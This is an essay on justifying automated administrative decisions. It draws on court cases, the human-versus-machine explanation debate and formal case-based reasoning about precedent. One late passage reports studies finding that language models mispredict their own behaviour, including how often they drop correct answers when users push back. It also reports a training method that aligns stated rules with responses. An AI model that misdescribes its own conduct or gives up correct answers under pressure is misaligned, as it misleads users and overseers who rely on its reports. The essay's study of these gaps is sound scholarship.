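Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, present an objection to relying on information about design. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and will not say why. Instead she describes how she was appointed and under which laws, and shows that she takes care to avoid bias. All of this may be true and useful, but she has not treated the claimant as a rational person who can understand why the state decided against him.

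The comparison is a little unfair to Loi and colleagues, because they would also publish the system's goals. But the housing applicant could read a complete statement of the model's goals and accuracy and still not learn why the office refused *her*.

The office might answer that the model's accuracy is itself a good reason to follow it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi call this a second-order reason, a reason to act or not act on other reasons. They accept that agencies can sometimes rely on such reasons when the facts do not favour any option and someone still has to choose. They argue that a model's prediction is different because it supposedly rests on facts that make one outcome more likely than another. The office would be acting on those facts without telling the applicant what they were.

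### Good reasons on both sides

A more basic difficulty is that good reasons often support either decision. The office can defend its refusal by saying that grants are for people who cannot pay for a move. If the model had scored the applicant 0.58, the office could have defended a grant by saying that children should not lose their home over modest savings. If the office writes whichever reason fits the score, its letter gives the applicant no evidence that the score was right.

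Babic and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers can give false justifications, but reply that a duty to justify at least forces an office to commit to a claim others can examine. They also say an organisation that changes its rationale should disclose and defend the change. In their example, the health service that has been treating the sickest patients switches to treating the poorest after noticing a racial imbalance. The overall figures may then look balanced, but the switch still needs justifying.

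This is a reasonable answer for an auditor who can compare hundreds of letters, but the applicant sees only her own. An auditor would also have to check that the model's decisions follow the stated rationale, since the letters could be consistent even if the decisions were not.

Admissions to French Master's programmes show how a stated reason can hide the real one. Tajouri and colleagues take this example from *Contester Parcoursup*, a 2024 book about appeals. The regulations prohibit selection by grades, but the director of a law programme said that grades decide in practice. The admissions platform records that a rejected candidate's level was "satisfactory" while successful candidates were "excellent". One candidate with a respectable record, who wanted to become a notary and had completed internships in the profession, felt that nobody had taken this into account. Preferring excellent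 candidates sounds like a good reason, but she could not challenge the use of grades unless she found out about it.

Hadfield's account allows for this kind of complaint. She thinks people do not need the causal details of a decision except where a rule makes them relevant. The exception is large, because bans on discrimination and bribery are rules about what may influence a decision. If a bank justifies refusing a loan by stating that it would be unprofitable, that satisfies her only if race did not drive the refusal, and nobody can tell that from the statement.

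Language models make the problem more pressing, because they can write a plausible defence of almost any outcome in seconds. Górski hopes to use them to draft justifications from the facts of a credit case and the output of technical explanation methods. He recognises that these justifications may only seem convincing, and proposes adding a layer of logical rules written by experts. Babic and colleagues would have humans do the justifying, because facts alone cannot settle which values should prevail.

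### Reasons the official actually considered

Sarid and Ben-Zvi think administrative law already rules out reasons of convenience, because it requires officials to give reasons they actually considered. They don't think this requires a full causal account of the decision, and they agree with Babic and colleagues that describing the chemistry in an official's brain would justify nothing.

They support this with the moral argument that giving people the reasons for a decision treats them as able to understand and assess it. An unexplained model therefore has a moral drawback, although speed and accuracy may sometimes outweigh it. They also think the legal basis matters. If a statute tells an official to assess how dangerous someone is, she will struggle to show how an inscrutable score helped her do so in a particular case. If the statute tells her to use the score, she can more easily connect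 it to her task.

In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, a reply to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, Jacob Livingston Slosser and Henrik Palmer Olsen deny that a justifying reason has to start as somebody's motive. They argue that officials act for an institution, so what should matter in law is the institution's reasons and how good they are, not what one official was thinking. This works well for an honest office with a settled policy, but it is less helpful when the institution's official reason hides its real one.

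The law on giving reasons varies. Sarid and Ben-Zvi note that public bodies in England have no general duty to give reasons, although courts require them where they are needed to scrutinise a decision. Scholars of American administrative law disagree about how well opaque models fit its principles. Bell (2021) thinks such models threaten the principle that agencies should judge people individually by announced criteria, while Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expects that responsible use could satisfy the law's long-standing requirements.

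### Late reasons and false reasons in American law

American courts have had to decide whether a good reason can justify a government decision that was made for a different reason. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let managers who bought shares in their company during its reorganisation convert them on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission said that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing its experience with reorganisations. The Court would not consider this defence, because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order. The Commission later reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new order.

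The Court applied the rule again in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security had ended DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. Her stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later her successor added new reasons in a memorandum. The Court disregarded them because the department had chosen to defend its original decision, though it could have made a new one on new grounds.

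*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned whether an agency's reason was genuine, rather than when the agency gave it, as in *Chenery* and *Regents*. The Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court accepted that the evidence could support asking the question. But the record showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the matter back. This is awkward for the view that good reasons suffice, because the Court rejected a decision that it thought an honest official could have defended.

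Employment discrimination law is even stricter about motive. An employer accused of deliberate discrimination can offer a lawful reason, and the worker can try to show that it is a pretext. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper that had dismissed a 62-year-old employee discovered during her age discrimination case that she had copied confidential documents. It argued that it would have dismissed her for this anyway. The Supreme Court held that the discovery could limit what she recovered but did not excuse the newspaper, because the newspaper could not have acted on something it did not know. Other rules fit Babic and colleagues' view better. For example, American law also restricts employment practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without an adequate business reason, whatever the employer's motive.

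The appeal-court analogy works better for courts than for public offices. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court restated the rule that an appeal court should uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason. This goes further than Babic and colleagues, who have the appeal court review only the reasons the trial judge gave. But the Supreme Court refused to extend the rule to decisions that the legislature has left to an agency's judgement, because a court that supplied a better reason would be making the agency's choice for it. A housing office deciding who deserves a grant looks more like an agency than a lower court.

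The analogy holds for routine review. American courts do not normally investigate officials' states of mind without a strong showing of bad faith, a requirement the Supreme Court kept in *Department of Commerce*. An official may also have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated reason. Similarly, a court could often assess the grounds for a housing refusal without examining the model.

None of these cases involved a model, but they suggest when an office using one would be in legal trouble. The office could satisfy *Chenery* by stating its grounds when it refuses the applicant instead of waiting for her to appeal. But if it refuses everyone who scores below 0.5 and then writes grounds to match, those grounds are closer to the contrived reason in the census case. The challengers in that case could show that the Secretary's reason was contrived because they had obtained internal documents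 and testimony. To show the same about the housing office's grounds, the applicant's lawyers would need records of how officers used the scores, and probably a chance to test the model.

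## The view that machines owe no more than human decision-makers

Some philosophers and lawyers think an applicant refused housing by a model is owed roughly the same as one refused by a housing officer. The officer would give her a few sentences of reasons and perhaps a chance to appeal, but no lawyer could rerun the officer's decision with altered applications to see which fact made the difference.

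Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, set out the best-known argument for this view. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions but don't think the explanation has to reveal a system's inner workings. A UK House of Lords committee said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard, because people cannot report the mental processes behind their own choices, and psychologists have found that they often misdescribe what influenced them. Even judges, who publish reasons, settle some matters that appeal courts are reluctant to reopen, such as whether a witness was believable.

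### Reasons in terms of beliefs and aims

The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, the design stance uses how a thing's parts work together, and the intentional stance uses someone's beliefs and aims. An intentional explanation might be that Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. An account of her neurons would not help a friend who asked why she stayed in.

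Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same form as Mary's. Usually one factor out of three or four is decisive, and the official names it and defends it in a few lines. They would explain a model's decisions at this level too.

In practice, Zerilli and colleagues come close to supporters of disclosure. They recommend styles of explanation that other researchers had drawn from work on interpretable models and from legal commentary on the GDPR. For example, a car insurer could list how strongly each factor counted (feature attribution), or tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night (counterfactual explanation). Rudin objected that an explanation of a black box may misdescribe it. Zerilli and colleagues would answer that the reasons people give also simplify what goes on in their heads, and that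 we accept them anyway.

They also consider whether machines deserve stricter treatment because one algorithm can decide millions of cases. They reply that a supreme court's rulings reach just as far, and that higher stakes call for more scrutiny whether a person or a machine decides. They also reject the argument that machines need stricter treatment because nobody can dismiss or fine an algorithm, since penalties exist to counter bad motives and algorithms have none. This second reply seems weak, because the threat of a penalty also makes officials check their work.

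This view has one exception. If AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, a stricter standard would probably be justified. The exception could be large, since offices often buy a model expecting it to do better than their staff.

### Four problems under one name

Brożek, Furman and colleagues argue in *The black box problem revisited* (2023) that complaints about black boxes conflate four problems: opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and justification. They think only strangeness and unpredictability are serious.

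Brożek and colleagues discuss opacity using the example of software that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. Its designers know that it searches past cases for patterns, but not which pattern led to a particular sentence. Brożek and colleagues reply that we know even less about judges, because scientists are still working out how human minds find patterns. But a defendant wants to know why he received his own sentence, and a general understanding of machine learning won't tell him. The comparison shows that judges are opaque too, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless.

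They argue that justification is a problem only for those who think a decision's justification comes from how it was reached. If a justification can come afterwards, a machine's decision can have one. They propose a system with two modules. An "intuitive" module learns from past cases and suggests a decision, and a "rational" module then uses formal logic to work backwards from the decision to legal grounds for it. If it finds none, it can reject the decision and have the intuitive module suggest another, or the two modules can revise the decision together.

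This is better than writing a letter to fit a score, because the search for grounds can change the result. It would do so less often where grounds are easy to find. The housing office has respectable grounds for either answer, so a module that checked decisions only against the grant rules would rarely reject one. If the module also had to reconcile each decision with earlier ones, this refusal would be harder to justify.

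Strangeness arises because people explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires so automatically that human decisions seem transparent. Brożek and colleagues doubt that we can explain software's behaviour this way once we know how it works, so they expect the strangeness to last, even though people soon got used to cars and telephones. Unpredictability is a problem because people like answers they expect. Nobody would question an absurdly complicated algorithm that had added small numbers correctly several million times. But organisations use machine learning hoping to find what people miss, so its most valuable answers will often be surprising.

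Both problems are most serious when a model disagrees with human decision-makers. A model that always agreed with housing officers could save time but could never correct their mistakes. However, a model disagrees with officers both when it corrects a mistake and when it makes one they would have avoided, and the applicant cannot tell from her surprise which has happened. If a second officer had refused her, she could at least guess that this officer was stricter about savings. She has no similar way to make sense of the model's refusal, so she may see it as a malfunction rather than a difference of opinion.

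Brożek and colleagues think people can accept even a surprising decision if they get a simplified description of the algorithm and a good justification afterwards. That seems too little when the decision departs from precedent or human judgement, because a reason for refusing the applicant does not explain why the model's assessment of her savings should prevail over an officer's.

### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

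Experiments by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, help to explain why algorithms seem stranger than people. Three of them, each with about 400 people recruited online, concerned a prisoner's risk of reoffending, a job applicant's video interview and a scan for osteoarthritis. Participants read that either a person or an algorithm made the assessment, and rated how well they understood the process on a scale from 1 to 7. Half gave their rating straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail. The average ratings were:

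| Assessment | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding without first explaining the process were far more confident that they understood the human's decisions than the machine's. For reoffending, the gap was 1.39 points, a little under one standard deviation. Having to explain the process lowered confidence in both cases, but more for the human. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant in all three experiments, though small (a partial eta squared of 0.02 or 0.03).

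Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does much the same. To test this with another 400 participants, they told some that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and others that ordinary people find it very difficult. They then measured how far ratings fell after participants tried to explain the process. For a judge, ratings fell by 1.38 points among those told it was easy and 0.48 among those told it was difficult, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). For an algorithm, the message made little difference (d = 0.11).

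In a further experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, which made the radiologist seem stranger to them from the start. Their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist then fell by only 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for those who had not done the writing (d = 0.53).

These results support the claim that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. The experiments measured confidence, not the accuracy of explanations, so they don't show that people and algorithms are equally hard to understand. Assuming that others think as we do may work fairly well when they are similar to us. Participants also had no information about how the decision-maker worked, so the results may not apply to someone who has received a letter giving reasons.

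In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people, but argues that what remains hidden is more dangerous in AI. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way, so we know roughly what to expect of them. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so a model may discriminate in ways that are less familiar and harder to detect than a prejudiced official's. Hill denies that this is a double standard, because the same wariness would apply to a new kind of human whose mind varied this much. It is plausible that AI systems can make a wider range of mistakes, but Hill may overstate how uniform people are, since two housing officers can disagree about the same file.

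### Two situations that call for more

In a 2022 reply to Zerilli and colleagues, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans in two kinds of situation.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that explaining a system from the intentional stance, in terms of beliefs and decisions, is not enough when the fault lies in the design. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system for adjusting the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, which failed. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This leaves out what engineers most needed to know, that one broken sensor could bring down the plane. They add that people can redesign algorithms much more easily than brains, and so bear more responsibility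 for what algorithms do. They treat holding algorithms to a higher standard than people as a default that other considerations can outweigh, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system.

The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes, which nobody can describe in terms of beliefs and reasons even when they work well. Suppose a network detects dogs in photographs from 1,200 pixel values. It may depend on a quantity such as one pixel's value to the seventh power divided by the cube of another's, and nobody can say what belief about dogs this represents. One could report that the answer would have changed if a certain pixel had been blue, but this might not hold for the next photograph. Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it helps to predict behaviour, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think we have to explain such systems by their design instead.

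The second argument does not apply to a housing model with three familiar inputs, though it might if the office added years of bank transactions. The first could apply, for instance if the software counted everything in a joint account as the applicant's own savings. But in the Boeing case, engineers and investigators needed the technical explanation more than the passengers did. The example therefore better supports giving auditors access to a model's design than sending the design to every applicant. Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of this, since they want independent reviews wherever the stakes are high.

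### Living up to the reasons one gives

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people differ from machines in what they do after giving a reason. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience. If she then hires somebody with just as little, she can expect complaints, so she has a motive to make experience count. Even if lack of experience wasn't why she rejected the first candidate, it can become a real reason in her later decisions.

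Some evidence supports the claim that people live up to the reasons they give. Peters cites follow-ups to experiments in which psychologists tricked people into defending choices they had not made. Participants tended to stick with the choices they had defended. In a study of political attitudes, the change was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons. Peters also infers that people mostly live up to their reasons because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. This inference is less convincing, since somebody has to compare a person's decisions to notice an inconsistency. A housing officer could contradict her own letters for years without any applicant finding out.

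The AI systems Peters had in mind use one program to decide and another, such as LIME, to explain, and the explanation has no effect on later decisions. If the second program makes the kind of mistake Rudin described, citing age when the model used ethnicity, the mismatch will continue until a programmer corrects it. A person who cited age would tend to start relying on it. Peters therefore worries that human-style reasons from a machine will mislead people, who are used to others acting in line with the reasons they give.

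Even if this is right about people, an officer's consistency mainly benefits later applicants. An applicant refused on an invented ground gains nothing from the officer's later consistency unless she applies again.

Today's language models don't quite fit the description, because one model can both make a decision and write the reasons for it. Within one conversation, those reasons become part of the text the model continues from. But an office would probably process each application separately, so a reason given to one applicant wouldn't affect the next case unless someone included it in the model's input.

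Models' statements about themselves are also a poor guide to what they do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The predictions had almost no correlation with their measured behaviour (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but they did about as well when asked about capable AI agents in general (0.28). The most advanced models showed no more knowledge specific to themselves. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports a similar gap, with models describing themselves as 77.5% altruistic but acting altruistically 65.6% of the time. Both studies concern general self-descriptions, so they are only indirect evidence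 about the reasons models give for particular decisions.

Training can supply some of the missing feedback. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model state a rule for a type of request and, separately, respond to a request of that type. AI judges scored how well the rule and the response matched, and training rewarded better matches. When the researchers adjusted the model's behaviour to fit its rules, its failure rate on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. When they adjusted the rules to fit the behaviour, another model's success at predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%.

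So AI systems can now bring their conduct into line with what they say, but here developers create that link during training. Writing a refusal letter does not commit a finished model to anything, and rules about harmful requests are probably easier to follow than a judgement about savings and eviction.

### What parity would require of the housing office

Holding the model to the same standard as an officer would still require a good deal of the office. An officer could tell the applicant that her savings were the deciding factor, and defend the view that someone with that much money can pay for a move. If she replied that she already owed the money to her landlord, the officer could reconsider. To match this, the office would need someone who can defend the weight the model gives to savings and has the power to change the result.

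An officer also could not justify departing from the earlier grant just by saying that she gives savings more weight, so the office cannot justify the model's departure that way either. And if officers tend to follow the reasons they have given when they decide later cases, the office would have to make sure the model does the same, by checking its later decisions against the grounds stated in the office's letters.

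Holding automated and human decisions to the same standard leaves open how much explanation that standard should require. Where officials have no general duty to give reasons, as in England, equal treatment could sometimes leave an applicant with none. European law gives applicants a right to learn the procedure actually applied when a machine refuses them, but not when an officer alone does. Lawmakers could remove the difference by requiring less explanation for automated decisions or more for human ones. But an office can easily run thousands of altered applications through a model, and it is hard to see why it should withhold the results from the applicant just because an officer could not have provided them.

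## The view that a decision is justified by its fit with earlier cases

The housing applicant can complain that the office paid someone with a weaker claim. If a decision is justified by its fit with earlier ones, the office has to follow the earlier grant or point to a relevant difference between the two applicants. Describing the model or defending the office's policy in general would not answer her complaint.

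Lawyers have long argued from earlier cases, because courts try to treat like cases alike. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have turned this practice into rules precise enough for a computer to apply. The rules can show when a decision departs from precedent, and some researchers now use them to defend the outputs of models whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

### Factors for each side

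Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley's program HYPO generated arguments about American trade secrets law. No clear rule settles most of these disputes, so courts weigh considerations on each side, which researchers call factors. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed an employee to get the secret and weaker if anyone could discover the secret by taking the product apart.

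Vincent Aleven developed the approach further in a program called CATO. Bench-Capon (2021) explains in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* that CATO had 13 factors for each side and built arguments in three steps. One side cites a past case it wants the court to follow. The other side points to a relevant difference, or cites a past case that went the other way. The first side then tries to show that the difference is unimportant. CATO grouped its factors under broader headings to help with this last step. For example, if the precedent involved deception and the new case involves bribery, the plaintiff can reply that both are improper ways to get a secret.

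HYPO and CATO could produce arguments for either side, but they were not designed to show when earlier cases require a court to decide a particular way. The philosopher John Horty addressed that question in 2011, and most later work builds on his answer.

### When an earlier case settles a new one

Horty represents a precedent as two sets of factors and an outcome, *s*. Call the factors that favoured the winning side *P* and those that favoured the losing side *Q*. Suppose a new case has factors *P′* in favour of the same outcome and *Q′* against it. The precedent forces outcome *s* in the new case if:

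P ⊆ P′ and Q′ ⊆ Q

The a fortiori constraint, from the Latin for "with stronger reason", requires the new case to have everything that favoured the winning side in the precedent. Anything in the new case that counts against that side must also have been in the precedent.

The two housing applications look like this:

| | In favour of a grant | Against a grant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier applicant | eviction notice | savings above 2,000 euros | grant |
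| New applicant | eviction notice, children | savings above 2,000 euros | refusal |

The new applicant has everything in her favour that the earlier one had, plus children, and nothing more against her. The precedent therefore requires granting her application, so the refusal departs from it.

Researchers call a collection of past cases a case base, and call it consistent if the cases never require opposite outcomes for the same facts. The office's files were consistent when they held only the earlier grant, which implies that an eviction notice outweighs savings. The refusal implies that savings outweigh an eviction notice and children together. If the office keeps both decisions as precedents, it will have to both pay and refuse the next person who has an eviction notice, savings above 2,000 euros and nothing else against them.

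Suppose the new applicant also received a grant within the past year, which counts against her. *Q′* then contains a factor that is not in *Q*, so the precedent no longer forces a grant. The office can distinguish the earlier case by pointing out that the earlier applicant had no recent grant. It could also distinguish the case if the new applicant had no eviction notice, because she would then lack a factor that favoured the earlier applicant. It could not distinguish the case by pointing to her children, since that difference makes her claim stronger.

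Distinguishing a precedent shows only that the office is free to choose, not that the refusal is right. These four factors can occur in 16 combinations. The earlier grant settles the four with an eviction notice and no recent grant. If the office refuses the applicant who has had a recent grant, that refusal settles four more, those with both savings and a recent grant. Earlier cases cannot justify the first decision on any of the remaining eight, so the office needs some other kind of reason for it.

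This version of the theory is Horty's result model, which uses only the facts and the outcome. His reason model also uses the judge's stated reason. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) represent this reason as *X*, a set of some or all of the factors in *P*. The judge considered *X* enough to outweigh everything in *Q*, so the new case needs to contain *X* but not the rest of *P*.

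Suppose an officer once gave a grant to someone with an eviction notice, children and savings, and wrote that the eviction notice alone was enough. Under the result model, her decision helps only applicants who have both an eviction notice and children, while under the reason model it helps anyone with an eviction notice and nothing counting against them except savings.

Bench-Capon gives the example of *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a case about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason won although others could easily copy the drink. He had kept the recipe secure and the drink was unique, but the decision's passage on copying does not mention its uniqueness. Under the result model, a later defendant could distinguish the case because the new product was not unique. Under the reason model, the case can support the broader point that keeping a recipe secure outweighs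 the ease of copying it.

Under the reason model, an official's letter also matters whatever her motives were. If she really approved the grant because she felt sorry for the children, the office still has to treat an eviction notice as enough next time. Peters thought people tend to live up to the reasons they give because others expect it. The reason model makes this a requirement for the whole office.

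### Defending a model with its training data

A model's training data can resemble a case base, with the facts and outcome of each past case. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, use this data to defend a model's outputs. Their method needs the training data, the direction in which each feature counts, and the model's output, but no access to the model's inner workings. Unlike HYPO and CATO, the method starts from an outcome the model has already chosen and looks for precedents to support it.

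The software constructs an argument between a proponent and an opponent of the outcome. The proponent begins by citing a "best" precedent. This is a past case with the same outcome, chosen so that no other case with that outcome has only some of its relevant differences from the current case. The opponent can point out those differences or cite a past case that went the other way.

Prakken and Ratsma illustrate this with a trade secrets dispute. The defendant bribed an employee, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. But the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret, and the product could be reverse-engineered. If a model finds for the plaintiff, the proponent cites an earlier case in which the plaintiff had taken security measures and been deceived, and won despite having told outsiders and the information being available elsewhere.

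The opponent objects that the present case involved no deception, and that the product in the precedent could not be reverse-engineered. The proponent replies that bribery can take the place of deception, and that reverse engineering is much like finding the information elsewhere. Anyone who accepts both replies can substitute these facts into the precedent, and the plaintiff must then win. The opponent can also cite a bribery case that the defendant won, but the proponent can answer it with the amended precedent. The result is a list of assumptions that someone must accept for the precedent to support the decision.

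Bench-Capon thinks this method leaves too much for the reader to sort out. It also lets the proponent reply that the lack of deception doesn't matter because this time the information was not available elsewhere, even though availability has nothing to do with whether the defendant behaved improperly. Bench-Capon would organise the argument around the legal issues, such as whether the information was secret and whether the defendant obtained it by improper means. The difference between bribery and deception would then no longer matter, because nobody disputes that bribery is improper.

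Prakken and Ratsma also extend the method to features with more than two values, which they call dimensions. For example, the office could record how much each applicant has saved instead of whether the savings exceed 2,000 euros. If it once gave a grant to someone with 6,000 euros, it would have to give one to an otherwise identical applicant with 3,000. When a new case is weaker than the precedent on some dimensions, the proponent can argue that its strengths on others compensate.

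But the proponent can always win if the data contain a past case with the same outcome and some similarity to the new one. The rules let the proponent reply that a difference does not matter without naming anything that makes up for it. Suppose the housing office once refused someone who had savings above 2,000 euros and neither children nor an eviction notice. The proponent could cite that case to defend refusing the applicant. The opponent would object that she has children and is facing eviction. Nothing else in her file counts against her, so the proponent could only assert that these facts make no difference.

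Prakken and Ratsma admit this is a weak justification. They say the user at least learns from it that defending the outcome means making the case base inconsistent. That would be useful to an auditor or a conscientious housing officer. But if the office sent the applicant only the citation of the earlier refusal, it would mislead her about how well precedent supported the outcome.

The office could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which facts can make up for which weaknesses. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) examines what such rules should look like. For instance, if one set of facts makes up for a weakness, it may seem that adding more favourable facts should not undo this. The paper also argues that the rules should take account of the precedent's own values. When judging the risk of reoffending, an age gap of five years between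 two people might be too small to matter, while a gap of thirty years might matter. The paper leaves the choice of rules to whoever applies the method, and Prakken and Ratsma's experiments allowed every reply of this kind.

It is also unclear whether people will find these arguments satisfying. Prakken and Ratsma did not test them on users. They mention an experiment in which case-based explanations gave people a weaker sense of justice than other kinds did, and suggest that this may be because people understood the case-based explanations better.

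### How often data break the rule

Prakken and Ratsma tried the method on three public datasets, which cover mushrooms that are edible or possibly poisonous, telecom customers who stayed or left, and applicants to master's programmes. They counted a case as consistent if no other case in the data forced the opposite outcome.

| Data | Cases | Consistent cases | Cases to remove for full consistency | Average number of best precedents |
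|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 0.3% | 82 |
| Telecom customers | 7,032 | 48.4% | 11.4% | 77 |
| Admissions | 500 | 79.8% | 3.2% | 106 |

When a case has about 80 or 100 best precedents, choosing one is fairly arbitrary. Van Woerkom and colleagues reduced the average number of best precedents to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6 by preferring those that the new case falls short of on the fewest features, and then those with the most identical features. They describe their definition as somewhat ad hoc.

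The telecom data show that a matching precedent can prove little about whether a decision is correct. Prakken and Ratsma trained a model to predict which customers would leave, then looked for past customers whose cases forced the same answer. They found one for 96.9% of the model's correct predictions and 93.5% of its incorrect ones. The gap was wider in the admissions data, at 95.1% against 68.8%. An office with a large and inconsistent set of files could find a precedent for almost any decision.

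Checking for precedents on the other side is more informative. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the telecom model scored 0.891 for customers whose cases were consistent with the rest and 0.722 for the others. Warning officers when precedents conflict could therefore help them see when to be more careful with a model's answer.

None of this measures how consistent real institutions are. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) point out that the telecom company is fictional and the admissions data seem to be at least partly invented, so they also tested real data on people whom COMPAS had assessed for risk of reoffending. The data covered each person's age, sex, type of charge, prior offences, time in jail and custody, and whether they reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the 5,873 cases were consistent.

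A few unusual cases caused most of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend. As a precedent, his case forces the same outcome for anyone who is no younger, has no more prior offences and is no worse placed on the other features. Of the 4,036 people this covers, 1,765 did reoffend. Another was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who did reoffend, and her case wrongly forces that outcome for 2,296 people.

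Van Woerkom and colleagues explain that reoffending does not follow precedent. If an older woman with no record commits a crime, it doesn't follow that anyone else will. To check this, they kept only age and prior offences and replaced the real outcomes with those of a simple risk rule, which made the data fully consistent. The rule predicted reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three.

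So the method suits records of judgements better than records of events. If the housing model learned from officers' decisions, the office can reasonably treat its training data as precedents. If it instead learned from whether past applicants managed to move without help, the data contain no decisions to follow. The office could use those data to argue that its predictions are accurate, but that is a different justification from fit with earlier decisions.

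### When precedents conflict

Real decisions sometimes conflict, and then the a fortiori constraint alone cannot settle a new case. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, met a similar problem when they built a classifier that decides new cases by comparing them with old ones. Some past cases had the same recorded features but different outcomes. On COMPAS data, the basic version's average accuracy across different settings was 49.1% when they kept the contradictory cases, 57.3% when they removed them, and 64.1% when they used whichever outcome was more common.

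Following the majority makes sense for prediction, but it is an odd way to justify a decision. The office could turn a departure into a precedent just by repeating it. If the housing model refused 20 people who had both an eviction notice and savings, the earlier grant would no longer count.

When precedents conflict, courts consider which court made each decision and when. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example from trade secrets law. In one case, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, although the product could be reverse-engineered and the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret. In another, the plaintiff had a stronger claim, because the defendant had used deception and the plaintiff had told nobody, but still lost. The two precedents require opposite outcomes in a new case with all four of these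 factors. In common law systems such as England's, the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail.

*When Precedents Clash*, an earlier paper by Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), works out which precedents are still in force. It excludes decisions by courts that cannot bind the one hearing the new case, decisions overruled by a court with the power to do so, and decisions made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent. Both papers present formal theories without testing them on real decisions.

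The theories suggest that an office using a model would have to decide how much authority the model's decisions have. If they rank equally with an officer's and the latest decision prevails, each refusal by the model replaces the earlier grant as a guide for the next applicant. But the housing model scored the applicant without checking the earlier grant. If that grant bound the office, the refusal resembles a decision made *per incuriam*, and the office should not follow it in later cases.

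### Whether the model follows the precedents

A precedent may support a decision without having influenced it. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their method shows how a different, more readable model can justify an output, and that this model may work completely differently from the one that produced the output. Van Woerkom and colleagues (2022) warn that citing precedents can easily turn into rationalising if the model's decision was based on something else.

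Prakken and Ratsma also reply to Rudin, who argued that a simplified copy of a model must be wrong somewhere. They say their method makes no predictions of its own, so it cannot compete with the model or distract people from its correct answers. This is a fair reply to the worry about accuracy, but it does not help an applicant who suspects that the model used her address as a proxy for ethnicity, because a precedent might support the refusal even if it did.

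Her complaint about the earlier grant is different because she can support it without knowing how the model works. She needs the two files and an agreed list of factors to show that the office refused someone with a stronger claim than a person it had paid. The a fortiori constraint is therefore more reliable for exposing a departure from precedent than for showing that a decision was sound.

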